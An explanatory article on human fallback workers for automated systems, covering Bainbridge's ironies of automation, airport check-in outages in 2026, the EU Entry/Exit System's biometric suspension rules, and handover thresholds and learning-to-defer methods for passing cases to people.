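# Human workers as fallbacks for automated systems

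## What a human fallback is

A human fallback is a person whom an organisation keeps available to do or decide what an automated system cannot. The system handles the ordinary cases, usually the great majority, and people handle the rest. Airports, airliner cockpits, hospitals, supermarket self-checkouts and robotaxi fleets all work this way. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were writing about the difficulties of the role more than forty years ago. Lawmakers and software companies now rely on human fallbacks for AI systems too.

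Airport check-in offers a simple example of a human fallback. A passenger who needs a visa for her trip can scan it in Ryanair's app before she leaves home. If the check succeeds, her boarding pass is marked "document verified" and she can skip the check-in desk. If it fails three times, the app shows a scan error or a rejection. According to Ryanair's *I uploaded my Visa Documentation*, the airline keeps a record of what she submitted, and she can check in for free at the airport by showing the original document to staff at the desk.

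Her case is an *exception*, a case that an automated system cannot or should not complete by its normal procedure. Her move from the app to the desk is a *handoff*, the passing of a case or of control from the system to a person. If the app rejected the visa but the agent finds it valid and checks her in, that is an *override*, a person's decision that replaces the system's output. If the app only failed to read the scan, there is no output to replace, and the agent simply does the check-in. *Manual mode* is the procedure by which staff do the work without the automated system. Free Press Journal's *Network Glitch At Mumbai Airport Impacts Digital Check-In* (2026) reports that airlines at Mumbai switched to manual mode one evening in October 2026, when a network fault hit the kiosks and boarding scanners and staff had to process passengers and tag bags by hand.

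Exceptions can be ordinary. Cathay Pacific's *Why can't I check in online?* lists, among other reasons, a ticket that the travel agent failed to update after a change, and an attempt to check in for the second flight of a trip before the first. Neither is much of an *edge case*, an unusual case near or beyond the limits of what a system's designers planned for. *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) defined exceptions as situations that computer systems cannot correctly process, and noted that they occur frequently. After an in-depth study of one working process, Strong and Miller concluded that for several types of exception it was better to design for people and computers together than to pursue full automation. Their study covered only one process, three decades ago, but it gives some reason to doubt that better software will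 eliminate exceptions.

Which cases reach the desk depends heavily on what was easy to automate. In *What Actually Happens When a Passenger's Travel Documents Get Checked*, Kheffache (2026) calls the passport the easy part, because passports are standardised and machine-readable. Visas and residence permits come in inconsistent formats, with conditions that vary by nationality and route, and he writes that most checking tools skip them. The pattern he describes is an old one, but he gives no figures. His account of rival tools also deserves some caution, because he is a product manager at the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, and is promoting its product that covers those documents.

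### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of human fallbacks is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She based her argument on other people's studies and what psychologists then knew about memory, skill and attention, rather than on experiments of her own.

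A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove her from the system, but he can automate only the tasks he can specify. The rest stay with the operator. They are an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody chose for suiting people or belonging together, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. Visas are an example in Kheffache's description. The check-in agent still handles them because most of the software could not, which is no reason to think that people find them easy.

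Bainbridge wrote that two tasks remain for the operator of an automatic plant. The operator monitors the system to check that it is working properly and, when it is not, takes over or calls someone more experienced to take over.

Taking over from an automated system requires physical skill, which fades without use. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions. After months of only monitoring, an operator overshoots, overcorrects, and then cannot tell whether the plant or her own actions are at fault. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire only by acting and seeing the results, and retrieve well only if they use it often. Finally, the operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what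 the process was doing, whereas somebody who must step in suddenly has to act on minimal information. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

Monitoring is harder than it looks, partly because people cannot watch for long a display on which almost nothing happens. Even a perfectly attentive monitor would have what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the monitor cannot check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear what standard she should use.

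So both jobs depend on skills that operators no longer practice once the process is automated. Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her day relied on monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills. Her remedies included having operators run the process by hand for part of each shift and practice on simulators. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training.

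Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute to Bainbridge's paper that reuses its title, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the original by late 2016, and argued that the problems it described remained unresolved. Citations measure influence, so the evidence on attention and skill loss has to be judged separately. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) accept Bainbridge's ironies but object to their own field's habit of treating human variability as a defect. They argue that designers never completely foresee real working conditions, and that systems mostly function because people adjust what they do to fill the gaps. On this view, operators do essential work all the time, not only when the machine fails. This seems compatible with Bainbridge, who also thought operators crucial, though it suggests that "fallback" understates their role.

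Bainbridge's argument about process plants applies only partly to a check-in desk. Agents don't have to keep a physical process stable, and a passenger can wait a few minutes while the agent looks up a rule. Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. She also pointed out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice as part of their normal work. An agent who sees rejected visas every day gets similar practice, provided she stays in the job. According to IATA, turnover among agents who check documents is high, and inexperienced staff struggle with the rules. Even for agents who stay, practice with visas does little to prepare them for an outage of the whole system.

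### Declared exceptions, outages and silent errors

The rejected visa is a *declared exception*, in which the system detects that it cannot proceed and requests human help. This is the easiest kind of failure for the fallback worker. She knows that there is a problem and which passenger it affects, and everyone else's check-in continues. She has to judge only one case, though she may also have to diagnose the problem, since the request can be vague. A travel agent quoted in Travel News' *Agents flag online check-in inconsistencies* complained that airlines' messages do not always make clear why online check-in has failed.

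An *outage* is a failure in which the system, or something it depends on, stops working for every case at once. On 30 October 2026, a fault in the network of ARINC, an American aviation communications provider, disrupted 13 airlines at Incheon Airport near Seoul. Three Chinese carriers nearly came to a standstill. By mid-afternoon, about 1,200 passengers were waiting at the counters, according to The Straits Times' *Incheon Airport check-in systems resume after 35 flights delayed*, and the three carriers were manually checking in only passengers whose flights were about to leave. The airport sent about 50 extra staff to guide passengers and manage the queues.

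The trouble at Incheon was easy to notice, and most of those 1,200 cases were probably simple ones, with a valid ticket, a valid passport and a bag. In an outage, people must do the whole job at volume, by a slower method, with a workforce that the airline has sized for normal days. The result can be much milder than at Incheon. Three days later, a fault in a passenger-data system shut down some airlines' kiosks at Changi Airport in Singapore for at least two and a half hours. Loi and Neo (2026), in *Some airlines hit by 3-hour self-service check-in kiosk 'global disruption'*, found queues at the staffed counters, where one family waited 35 minutes, but saw no delayed flights on the airport's information page that they could attribute to the fault.

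A *silent error* is a wrong output that the system gives without any sign of trouble. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) describes one case. In July 2020, an airline's newly upgraded reservation system checked in adult passengers with the title "Miss" as children and gave each a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg, because the programmers worked in a country where "Miss" means a girl and "Ms" a woman. On 21 July, a Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Majorca with 38 women checked in as children. The weight on its load sheet, which pilots use to work out take-off speeds and engine thrust, was 1,244 kg too low.

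Every passenger had checked in successfully, there was no error message, and the load sheet looked normal. But the pilots noticed that it listed 65 children, when the flight plan had led them to expect 29, and they discussed the difference. The commander recalled thinking the number was high but plausible, since passengers had been changing their trips at short notice before the airline's pandemic shutdown. They accepted the sheet. No harm followed, because they had allowed for a tailwind in their calculation and used marginally more thrust than the true weight required.

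Someone has to notice a silent error without a prompt, and the 737 case shows that this is harder than it sounds. The pilots were attentive, could see the discrepancy, and had a reasonable explanation for it. Hollnagel and Dekker explain why only some failures are obvious by treating a machine as a set of rules that determine what it does next, given its input and internal state. If no rule covers an input, the machine does nothing or falls back to a default state. If a rule covers the input but the input meant something else, the machine continues into a state that nobody anticipated. "Miss" was an input misunderstood in this way. An exception can be declared only where somebody has defined a boundary and the case visibly falls outside it.

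Bainbridge described a similar problem in process plants, where an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Some definitions of the fallback's job implicitly assume that they will. For Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take the wheel, FAME's glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) describes someone who is receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to evident failures. This leaves out silent errors. The omission is fair to the driver, who cannot respond to a signal that never comes, but something or someone else has to catch those errors.

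### Fallbacks, approvers and auditors

A human fallback sees only the cases that an automated system hands over or visibly fails to handle. Two other roles are easy to confuse with this one. An approver looks at every output before it takes effect, and an auditor examines outputs afterwards, usually a selection of them.

For the Birmingham flight, the pilots were approvers and the investigators were auditors. The pilots reviewed the load sheet before departure, as crews do on every flight, and could have refused it. The investigators later reran the take-off calculation with the true weight and established that the aircraft had been safe, a useful finding that came too late to affect the take-off.

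An approver's work grows with the total number of cases, while a fallback's grows only with the number of exceptions, which is why a fallback costs so much less. But a silent error never reaches the fallback unless she also has to monitor the system. An approver at least has the wrong output in front of her, and an auditor can prevent the next error of the same kind. One worker may hold more than one of these roles in a single shift. For example, an agent who deals with rejected visas at the desk may later glance at everyone's passport at the gate. Kheffache concedes that even his own product does not eliminate that second look in most cases.

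### Why organisations keep fallbacks

The simplest reason to use a human fallback is that some parts of a process are so rare or awkward that automating them would cost more than it is worth, as Bainbridge noted.

Law is another. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks passengers against a watch list. If the TSA has not responded by the time a passenger tries to check in, or has put a block on her, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the airline to ask her for an identity document, which she must present at the airport. IATA complains more generally that rules requiring manual checks of physical documents hinder automation.

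A third reason is that some customers need help from a person. IATA's product includes a version for staff, who scan documents on the passenger's behalf, because some passengers are old or uncomfortable with apps and some airports have poor connections. Bainbridge added that the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Liability is another reason. Airlines pay fines for boarding errors over travel documents, so they have good reason to want a person to check a doubtful visa before the aircraft leaves.

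Some of these arrangements are temporary. The airline in the "Miss" case spotted the fault on 10 July, eleven days before the Birmingham flight, when a dispatcher and a systems manager noticed a woman listed as a child. Staff then went through upcoming bookings by hand and changed "Miss" to "Ms" until the software could be repaired. Others last for years. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) dates the passenger's side of the watch-list rule to October 2008, and the rule is still in the Code. Pilots still take over from autopilots, as they did when Bainbridge wrote.

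A stopgap may be more fragile than a permanent post because nobody draws up a rota to cover it. The teams who corrected the bookings did not work at weekends, and online check-in for the Birmingham flight opened early on a Monday, before they were back. The programmers had added an automatic correction the previous week, but it could not change a booking once the passenger had checked in.

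## Airport check-in and border control when the software fails

Until the early 1980s, one airline agent did nearly all of check-in. The agent sold the ticket, allocated the seat, checked the documents, weighed the bags and printed the boarding pass, according to a 2010 guide to self-service bag tagging from America's National Academies. Software now does most of this work, and governments or outside suppliers own much of that software. When a step fails, the agent may see the right answer at once but have no power to give it.

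### The check-in sequence

Check-in starts when an app, a kiosk or an agent retrieves the booking. The usual problem is a ticket that no longer matches the booking, like the ones on Cathay Pacific's list. The airline's staff, or the travel agent who sold the ticket, can normally reissue it without approval from an outside authority.

The system then captures the passenger's documents. A scanner reads the two lines of characters at the foot of a passport's photo page. These lines cut long names short, and some passports print the expiry date on a different page. An agent can easily fix most failures at this step by looking at the passport and correcting the entry. But Kheffache also mentions someone at an IATA webinar who was getting wrong data from those two lines even when the check digit came out right. The check digit is calculated from the other characters to expose misreadings, so these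 errors could go unnoticed.

Next, software compares the documents with the entry rules of every country on the route. A passport has to be valid on arrival as well as at departure, which matters on a long overnight flight. A visa may not have started yet. Computers make these comparisons well but are much worse at handling exemptions. A passenger who needs no visa because she is married to a citizen of the destination cannot prove her exemption with any travel document. IATA's *Document is Scanned but the Passenger is Not Cleared. What's Next?* (2026) treats such cases as everyday.

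The airline has some discretion. For example, it can ask for proof of an onward ticket or take the passenger's word. But a check-in agent can't waive a visa requirement, and border guards at the destination can still refuse a passenger she has approved. She is predicting their decision, and the airline pays the fine if she is wrong. IATA suggests that passengers upload hard-to-check documents for an expert to review before travelling, so the human fallback for this step need not be at the airport.

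Many governments also want to approve passengers themselves before departure. SITA, an airport technology supplier, promotes its Advance Passenger Processing system as a way for governments to stop high-risk travellers before they board. The EU is preparing a similar check for ETIAS, its planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. An airline will query the system in the 48 hours before departure and wait for an "OK", according to the EU rules republished on the website Eurlexa.

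If the answer is no, the agent can look for a mistyped passport number and ask again, but she cannot override the refusal, even if it looks mistaken. If a technical failure prevents an airline from sending the query, the ETIAS rules provide fall-back procedures. An agent may therefore have more freedom when the system is down than when it is working and the answer is no.

Once the passenger has clearance, she gets her boarding pass and hands over her bag. In the National Academies guide, an employee weighs the bag, activates the tag and supervises the bag's entry into the baggage system, even where passengers tag their own bags. If the bag is over the weight limit, an airline's own agent can charge for it or waive the fee, as far as her employer allows. Where several airlines share a bag drop, the employee may work for the airport instead. He has to know each airline's limits and fees, and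 presumably has less freedom to waive them.

At the gate, staff compare the passengers who have boarded with those who checked in, and with their bags. The usual mismatch is a passenger who checked in but hasn't turned up. Security rules for international flights generally forbid the aircraft to leave with that passenger's bag unless it has had extra screening. If it hasn't, the gate agent has to delay departure until baggage handlers find and unload the bag.

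### Manual mode in practice

The manual procedure depends on what has failed. If only the kiosks are down, an agent can check people in at a working terminal, and the main drawback is delay. If her terminal is down too, she needs a printed passenger list, blank boarding passes, and another way to contact the government that has to clear each passenger.

Check-in agents' computer terminals often fail along with the kiosks because both depend on the same systems. Airports began to install shared terminals in 1984, and about 407 had them by 2008, according to the National Academies. A shared terminal connects to the computers of whichever airline's agent logs on. Airlines can therefore swap counters at busy times, but a fault in the shared software can disable every counter at once. In September 2025, a ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace, which supplies such software, forced staff at Heathrow,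 Brussels and Berlin to check passengers in by hand.

A similar thing happened in India in February 2026, when a fault hit Navitaire, whose platform handles reservations and check-in for many airlines. The Indian newspaper Mint quotes a passenger flying from Ranchi who could not check in online or at the staffed airport counters, which were also down, and had to wait outside the terminal with everyone else.

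The table below compares that outage with the three outages in autumn 2026 and with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty security software update disabled Windows computers around the world. The Incheon figures come from The Straits Times, the Changi figures from its article *Some airlines hit by self-service check-in kiosk disruption at Changi Airport*, the Mumbai figures from Gulf News' *Network glitch disrupts check-in at Mumbai airport, passengers face delays*, and the rest from Mint.

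| Outage | What failed | How long | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incheon, 30 October 2026 | ARINC communications network | About 13 hours | 13 airlines affected; at least 35 late flights; about 1,200 people waiting at 3.30 pm; some 50 extra staff |
| Changi, 2 November 2026 | Advance Passenger Processing | At least 2½ hours | Some kiosks down at all four terminals; no late flights apparent on the airport's information page |
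| Mumbai, 27 October 2026 | Airport network | About 50 minutes | Slow check-in and boarding for IndiGo and Air India; no effect on flights, according to the airport |
| India, February 2026 | Navitaire platform | 43 minutes, then about 15 more | Online check-in and counters down; no late flights, according to airline officials |
| Worldwide, July 2024 | Windows computers running CrowdStrike | Days | Airlines cancelled 16,896 of 411,009 flights over 72 hours |

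Only some of the flight cancellations during the CrowdStrike outage were due to it. Airlines cancelled just over 4% of flights, compared with 1.9% the week before, so the excess was roughly 9,000 flights.

The length of an outage seems to matter more than the number of systems it reaches. Passengers arrive well before departure, which leaves a margin that can absorb a short failure. One woman in a slow queue at Changi had about three hours before her flight to Fuzhou and thought a 30-minute wait acceptable. The 50-minute outage at Mumbai used up some of that margin, and airport sources still described gate changes and crew delays. The outage at Incheon lasted 13 hours, far longer than the margin.

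Manual mode also requires someone to decide who goes first. The worst-hit airlines at Incheon served passengers on imminent departures first. At Changi, staff moved passengers for a Garuda flight to Jakarta into a separate queue for a faster bag check, and the flight left on time. This is a sensible use of scarce agents, but everybody else keeps waiting, and if the fault lasts, more flights become urgent than the agents can handle.

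News reports of outages cover queues and late flights but rarely mention which checks staff skipped. At Changi, the system governments use to approve passengers failed, and there is no public account of how airlines obtained those approvals during the outage. A check-in agent who loses access to the database of entry rules has to remember the rules for each nationality, phone someone, or leave the check to border guards at the destination. European border law is much more explicit about which checks a guard may skip.

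### The Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) is a digital register of short-stay visitors from outside the Union. It replaces passport stamps with records that include fingerprints and a facial image. ABC Color's *Sector turístico pide suspender la recogida de datos biométricos en las fronteras* (2026) reports that the system was introduced gradually from 12 October 2025 and became fully operational in the 29 Schengen countries on 10 April 2026. By then the EES had recorded 45 million crossings, and guards had refused entry 24,000 times, according to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *Entry exit system becomes fully operational in Schengen area*.

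At an airport with working kiosks, a visitor scans her passport, fingerprints and face at a kiosk, then goes to a border guard, who matches her with the stored record. Elsewhere the guard does the whole registration. The guard therefore approves every passenger and is also the fallback when a kiosk fails. An airport industry spokesperson told CBS News' *Heading to Europe this summer?* that some airports could not connect their kiosks to the EES at all, and that dust and finger grease frequently put the others out of order because staff seldom clean them between passengers.

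A passport check takes 20 to 25 seconds without the EU's Entry/Exit System and 90 seconds with it, according to IATA's Rafael Schvartzman in Gulf News' *IATA says Europe's new border checks could trigger 6-hour airport queues*. A booth can serve 144 passengers an hour at 25 seconds each, but only 40 at 90 seconds each. A border post would need 3.6 times as many booths, each with an officer, to process passengers at its old pace.

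Suppose that 400 non-EU passengers arrive evenly over an hour at a hall with four open booths. At the old speed of 25 seconds per passenger, the booths can serve 576 an hour, and hardly anyone waits. At 90 seconds they can serve only 160, even if all the equipment is working. After an hour, 240 people are still in the queue, and the last of them waits another hour and a half.

IATA is lobbying for looser rules, so its figure needs checking against other sources. A Croatian police official quoted in Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* said that border control at a land crossing takes 60 to 70 seconds per person. At 70 seconds, a booth serves 51 people an hour, so the same traffic would still need almost three times as many booths as before. Rome Fiumicino's chief aviation officer told Yates (2026), in *Italian airport chief warns EU border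 system still causing lengthy waits*, that the average time to clear the border had almost tripled from about seven minutes, even though the airport had linked its automated gates to the EES. A roughly threefold slowdown therefore looks like a fair estimate, though much of the evidence comes from airports and airlines.

The slowdown should shrink as more visitors register, because a returning visitor only has to be checked against her existing record. Uku Särekanno of Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects things to settle in one or two years, according to Biometric Update's *Frontex warns EES border queues could persist for another two years*. A registration should last three years, but the same article describes many border posts taking fingerprints and photographs again at every visit. As long as that continues, Särekanno's estimate may be optimistic.

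### When guards may skip the biometrics

EU law provides two fallbacks for the EES, one for when the system stops working and one for when queues grow too long.

The founding regulation of the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES), in the chapter *Entry and Use of Data by Competent Authorities* (2017), sets out what border guards do when they cannot reach the central database. They store the record in the national interface that connects their country to it. If that fails too, they store it electronically at the border post. If neither is possible, they write the details down by hand, without biometrics, and stamp the passport. They enter everything in the central system once it recovers, where a marker shows that the record came through a fallback, and the next border post takes any missing fingerprints and photograph. Countries must equip every crossing point to store data locally at any time.

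This is a careful design. It gives guards a sequence of steps to try, keeps as much data as possible, and makes the gaps visible afterwards. But it depends on guards being able to tell when the system has failed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) allowed countries to suspend the Entry/Exit System (EES) fully or partly at a crossing point during its first 180 days if it broke down or waiting times became excessive. In a partial suspension, guards still recorded the passport and the crossing but took no biometrics. After 10 April 2026, countries could use only partial suspensions, for up to six hours at a time, when queues were excessive in exceptional circumstances. They had to tell the Commission within those six hours. This narrower power lasted 90 days, plus another 60 if fewer than 80% of the files created so far contained biometric data. It expired in early September.

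Suspending biometric collection gets a queue moving, but it postpones much of the work, because the passengers still have to give their fingerprints on a later trip.

Only governments could suspend the collection of biometrics, even if an airline had a half-empty aircraft at the gate. Governments also had no right to suspend it just to favour a particular group of tourists. In spring 2026, Greek officials announced that British visitors would not have to give biometrics that summer. The Greek foreign ministry soon said it knew of no exemption for specific nationalities, and the authorities explained that only crowding at a particular place could justify a suspension.

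### The queues since April 2026

In February 2026, when countries were supposed to be registering only 35% of eligible visitors, airports and airlines were already reporting waits of up to two hours (IATA, 2026). When full operation began on 10 April, waits reached two to three hours at some airports.

The Portuguese authorities were quick to use their power to suspend biometric checks. They stopped taking biometrics at Lisbon, Porto and Faro on the morning of 11 April and started again that afternoon. The next day, at Milan's Linate airport, where biometric checks continued, an easyJet flight to Manchester left with only 34 of its 156 passengers. A teacher from Yorkshire who missed the flight said two officers were working with one biometric machine while about 16 others stood unopened. The airline said the delays were outside its control and urged border authorities to make full use of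 the permitted flexibility.

French authorities eased the checks at Dover after severe delays over a holiday weekend in May, as The Connexion's *EES* reports. An airport trade association surveyed 45 of its airports and found peak queues of up to three and a half hours. Spain's interior ministry reported no significant incidents at airports, and the Dutch military police described only temporary delays from technical faults.

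Passengers also reported shorter waits than the trade associations did. Abta, which represents British travel agents, surveyed more than 2,000 travellers. Of those who had been through the EES, half waited less than half an hour and 87% less than an hour, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*. The two sets of figures don't really conflict, because the airports reported their worst hours and Abta reported what most people experienced. A border hall can be quiet for most of the day and overcrowded when four flights land together. Abta has an interest in reassuring holidaymakers, but it also had a reason to exaggerate the queues, because it wanted the power to suspend biometrics to remain in place.

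### After the summer flexibility ended

The power to suspend biometric checks when queues were long expired on 6 September 2026. On the first day without it, queues reached 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris, according to *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026).

At least nine countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Portugal, told the Commission that they would not enforce the EES checks in full until the technical problems were fixed, and Brussels informally allowed this with no apparent time limit. Gibraltar Chronicle's *Nine countries delay full EES checks amid technical problems* relays this from The Sunday Times and adds that the Commission declined to comment. Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, notes that Brussels had earlier insisted there would be no extension. Some airports in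 the nine countries were already using the system, including Frankfurt and Amsterdam's Schiphol, according to Interfax's *Девять стран ЕС отложили введение биометрического контроля EES на границе*, which cites The Guardian.

The Sunday Times described two technical faults. In some countries, guards could not open travellers' existing files, so they had to register people again. This was a declared exception, since the guard could see that the file was missing. In other countries, equipment collected fingerprints and photographs that never reached the central database. If the screen at the booth looked normal, this was a silent error, and the guard had no reason to start the fallback procedure for a failed connection.

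On 12 October the European associations of airports and airlines, ACI Europe and Airlines for Europe, reported that queues routinely exceeded two hours and could reach five. They asked the EU to permanently allow partial suspension and make five other changes, such as ending duplicate checks and duplicate traveller files. By late November, complaints also came from Tourism Manifesto, an alliance of more than 80 organisations from across the travel industry, which said some passengers had to stay on their aircraft until the terminal had space. It called the existing arrangement an informal grace period and expected stricter enforcement from January 2027.

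Biometric Update's *EU plans new digital travel app as part of new system* reported in early December that many crossing points still had biometrics switched off, but delays continued. Only Sweden and Portugal were using an app that lets visitors send some of their data in advance. The EU has agreed on a new app for all the countries, but the deadline for making the system behind it operational is four years after the law takes effect.

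An informal permission is a weak basis for a fallback. The summer rules set out the conditions for a suspension, its maximum length and whom to notify. Since September, border commanders in the nine countries have had to rely on an understanding that the Commission will not confirm in public. This understanding has probably prevented some very long queues, but it could end at short notice, and it leaves no official record of how often guards skip the biometrics.

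### Overriding lanes and gates

Airports use software to predict queues and assign lanes, and many borders have e-gates, automated barriers that compare a traveller's face with their passport. There is little evidence on how staff override these systems. No one seems to have published data on how often officers open a lane against the software's plan or send people from an e-gate to a booth, or on how this affects the queue.

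The evidence is mostly anecdotal. One passenger's account of unopened machines at Linate suggests that the choice of which equipment to use can matter as much as how well it works, though the officers may have had a reason. At the Bajakovo crossing between Croatia and Serbia, where waits passed three hours in April, police eased the congestion by using mobile devices. ACI Europe and Airlines for Europe count limited use of automated gates among the causes of the queues, according to International Airport Review's *All Border processing & customs articles*. These accounts don't show whether the officers' choices were better or worse than the software's.

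### What makes an airport fallback workable

Somebody nearby must have the authority to start the fallback, but the staff who face an angry queue at a border often lack it. Tourism Manifesto points out that the ministries responsible for the EES do not run the airports, so an airport could add kiosks or clear more space, but the ministries would decide how to use them. Incheon had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the airport had to ask the South Korean Justice Ministry for more immigration support.

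Staff also need some data that survives the failure. During the first 180 days of the EES, guards stamped every visitor's passport as well as making digital records, and the regulation specified which took precedence if they differed. The stamp counted if the database had no record, but a file with biometrics overrode a conflicting stamp. Airlines had to keep checking stamps for another 180 days. Stamping was extra work, but it gave everyone a paper record to rely on while the database was unreliable.

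Without such a copy, a fallback can amount to permission to skip the check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1620* (2022) sets out what guards may do when they cannot look up a visitor's ETIAS authorisation. They may ask her to show its status on a website, store her details and check them later, or be temporarily released from the duty to check. Releasing them keeps the queue short and may be reasonable for an hour, but it should not count as manual mode because nobody is doing the check by hand.

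Processing times depend on training. The Croatian official who gave the figure of 60 to 70 seconds said it depended on the officer's skill with the device. Someone who writes out boarding passes once a year will be slower still and more likely to make mistakes.

Finally, a fallback needs spare people who can do the job. The extra staff at Incheon helped with the queues, but nothing in the reports suggests that they could check anyone in. At Changi, some airlines' kiosks stayed down into the afternoon. China Southern had eight counters open, and its queue moved smoothly. Xiamen Airlines had four or five for ordinary passengers and two for priority customers, and its queue soon grew to about 50 people and reached the terminal entrance. The two airlines may have had different numbers of passengers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

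Some airport operators have hired extra staff because of the EES and trained employees to deal with unhappy passengers, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*. Border guards are harder to add because only governments can employ them. Tourism Manifesto considers it naive to expect governments to fund more staff and equipment as fast as the system requires.

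## Passing cases to people, and how many people must be ready

The number of people an organisation must keep ready depends on how often its system hands over a case and how long each case takes. Somebody has to choose how often the system hands over. Handing over more cases lets staff catch more of its mistakes, but they also spend more time confirming answers that were right anyway.

### The handover rule

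The standard rule for passing cases to people comes from research on machines that read printed characters. The machine can guess a smudged letter or reject it and leave it for a person. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow showed that the machine should reject a character whenever the probability of misreading it exceeds a fixed threshold. If a correct reading costs nothing, the threshold is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. No other rule produces fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

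Suppose that an error costs 500 and a person's time costs 2. The threshold is then 2/500, or 0.4%. This assumes that the person is always right. To allow for her mistakes, add their expected cost to the cost of her time. The system should hand over a case when

p × C > t + q × C

where p is the probability that the system is wrong about the case, q is the probability that the person would be wrong about it, C is the cost of an error and t is the cost of the person's time.

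If the person errs 1% of the time, handing over costs 2 + 0.01 × 500 = 7, and the threshold rises to 7/500, or 1.4%. If an airline's app has a 1% chance of misjudging a visa, it should keep the case, at an expected cost of 5. At a 3% chance, keeping the case would cost 15, so the app should pass it to an agent. The agent's mistakes account for 5 of the 7 that handing over costs, and her time for only 2, so the airline would gain more by improving her accuracy than her speed.

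The threshold should also vary with the case. If the agent gets 5% of unusual residence permits wrong, handing one over costs 27, and the app should keep any permit it has less than a 5.4% chance of misjudging. The threshold should also rise when the agent is busy, because t includes the cost of waiting for her. If a queue adds 10 to the cost of each handoff, the threshold in the original example rises from 1.4% to 3.4%, and a system that keeps its threshold fixed will go on sending cases to people who have no time for them.

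Organisations often can't quantify how bad an error would be, especially one that could injure somebody. But any threshold they set implies a judgement about that, even if nobody has written it down.

### Learning to defer

To apply the rule, a system must estimate the person's chance of error as well as its own. *Learning to defer* means training a system to make both estimates at once. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Mozannar and Sontag set out a widely used method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

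Their method adds "defer" to the system's list of possible answers. Each training example includes the correct answer and the answer that a person gave. Training raises the system's score for the correct answer and, if the person was right, its score for "defer". With enough examples, "defer" gets the highest score where the person is more likely than the system to be right. This is the handover rule in a form that ignores the person's time, though a designer can add a penalty for using it.

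The result can differ a lot from handing over every case in which the system has low confidence. An agent may not be able to read a badly blurred photograph of a visa either, so sending it to her achieves little unless she can see the original. The app may be unable to process a passenger who is exempt because of her marriage, but an agent who can read a marriage certificate may find the case easy.

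Learning to defer requires training cases with both a person's answer and the correct answer. Once a system handles the easy cases alone, it gets no new human answers for them. A system trained on the decisions of experienced agents will also defer too often if novices replace them. The basic method ignores queues, because it assumes the person is always free to take a case.

### When the system misjudges its own confidence

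Both approaches fail if the system's estimate of its own errors is wrong. A system is *calibrated* if it is wrong in about 2% of the cases where it estimates a 2% chance of error. Guo, Pleiss, Sun and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but overconfident. A simple correction, fitted to a separate set of examples, fixed much of the problem. But the correction is reliable only for cases that resemble those examples.

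Suppose a system estimates a 0.5% chance of error for a group of cases but gets 3% of them wrong. With a threshold of 1.4%, it keeps them all, at an expected cost of 15 each instead of the 7 it would cost to pass each one to a person. The mistakes among them are silent errors. The airline software that classed women titled "Miss" as children was an extreme example, because it registered no uncertainty and so no threshold would have sent those bookings to a person. An auditor can find such errors by checking a random sample of the cases in which the system was confident.

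An underconfident system sends people too many cases. A cautious company may choose this on purpose, and it seems harmless while staff have time to spare. It becomes a problem when something makes the whole system uncertain at once.

### Why the remaining work is harder

The number of cases a machine clears is a poor measure of how much work it saves. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cases are easy and take a person 1 minute each, and the other 50 are hard and take 8 minutes each. Without a machine, people spend 950 minutes on the easy cases and 400 on the hard ones, or 1,350 in total.

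Suppose that a machine clears 96% of the easy cases and none of the hard ones. People receive the remaining 38 easy cases and all 50 hard ones, which is 8.8% of the original number. But these cases take about 5 minutes each, or 438 minutes in total, which is 32% of the original work. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of cases would have only about a quarter of the people she needs.

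Making the machine better at easy cases hardly helps after that. Even if it cleared 99% of them, people would still have 30% of the original work. An agent used to get one hard case in twenty, with plenty of quick ones in between, but now more than half are hard. The estimate of 8 minutes per hard case may also be too low if agents used to learn from the easy ones.

Some evidence of this kind of shift comes from driverless vehicles. In early 2026, seven companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency of such help varies. Motional, also one of the seven, reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles. After software improvements, the share is about 6%. Motional did not publish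 the total number of interactions or how long they take, so the figures show that the mix changed but not how much work remains.

### Staffing for exceptions

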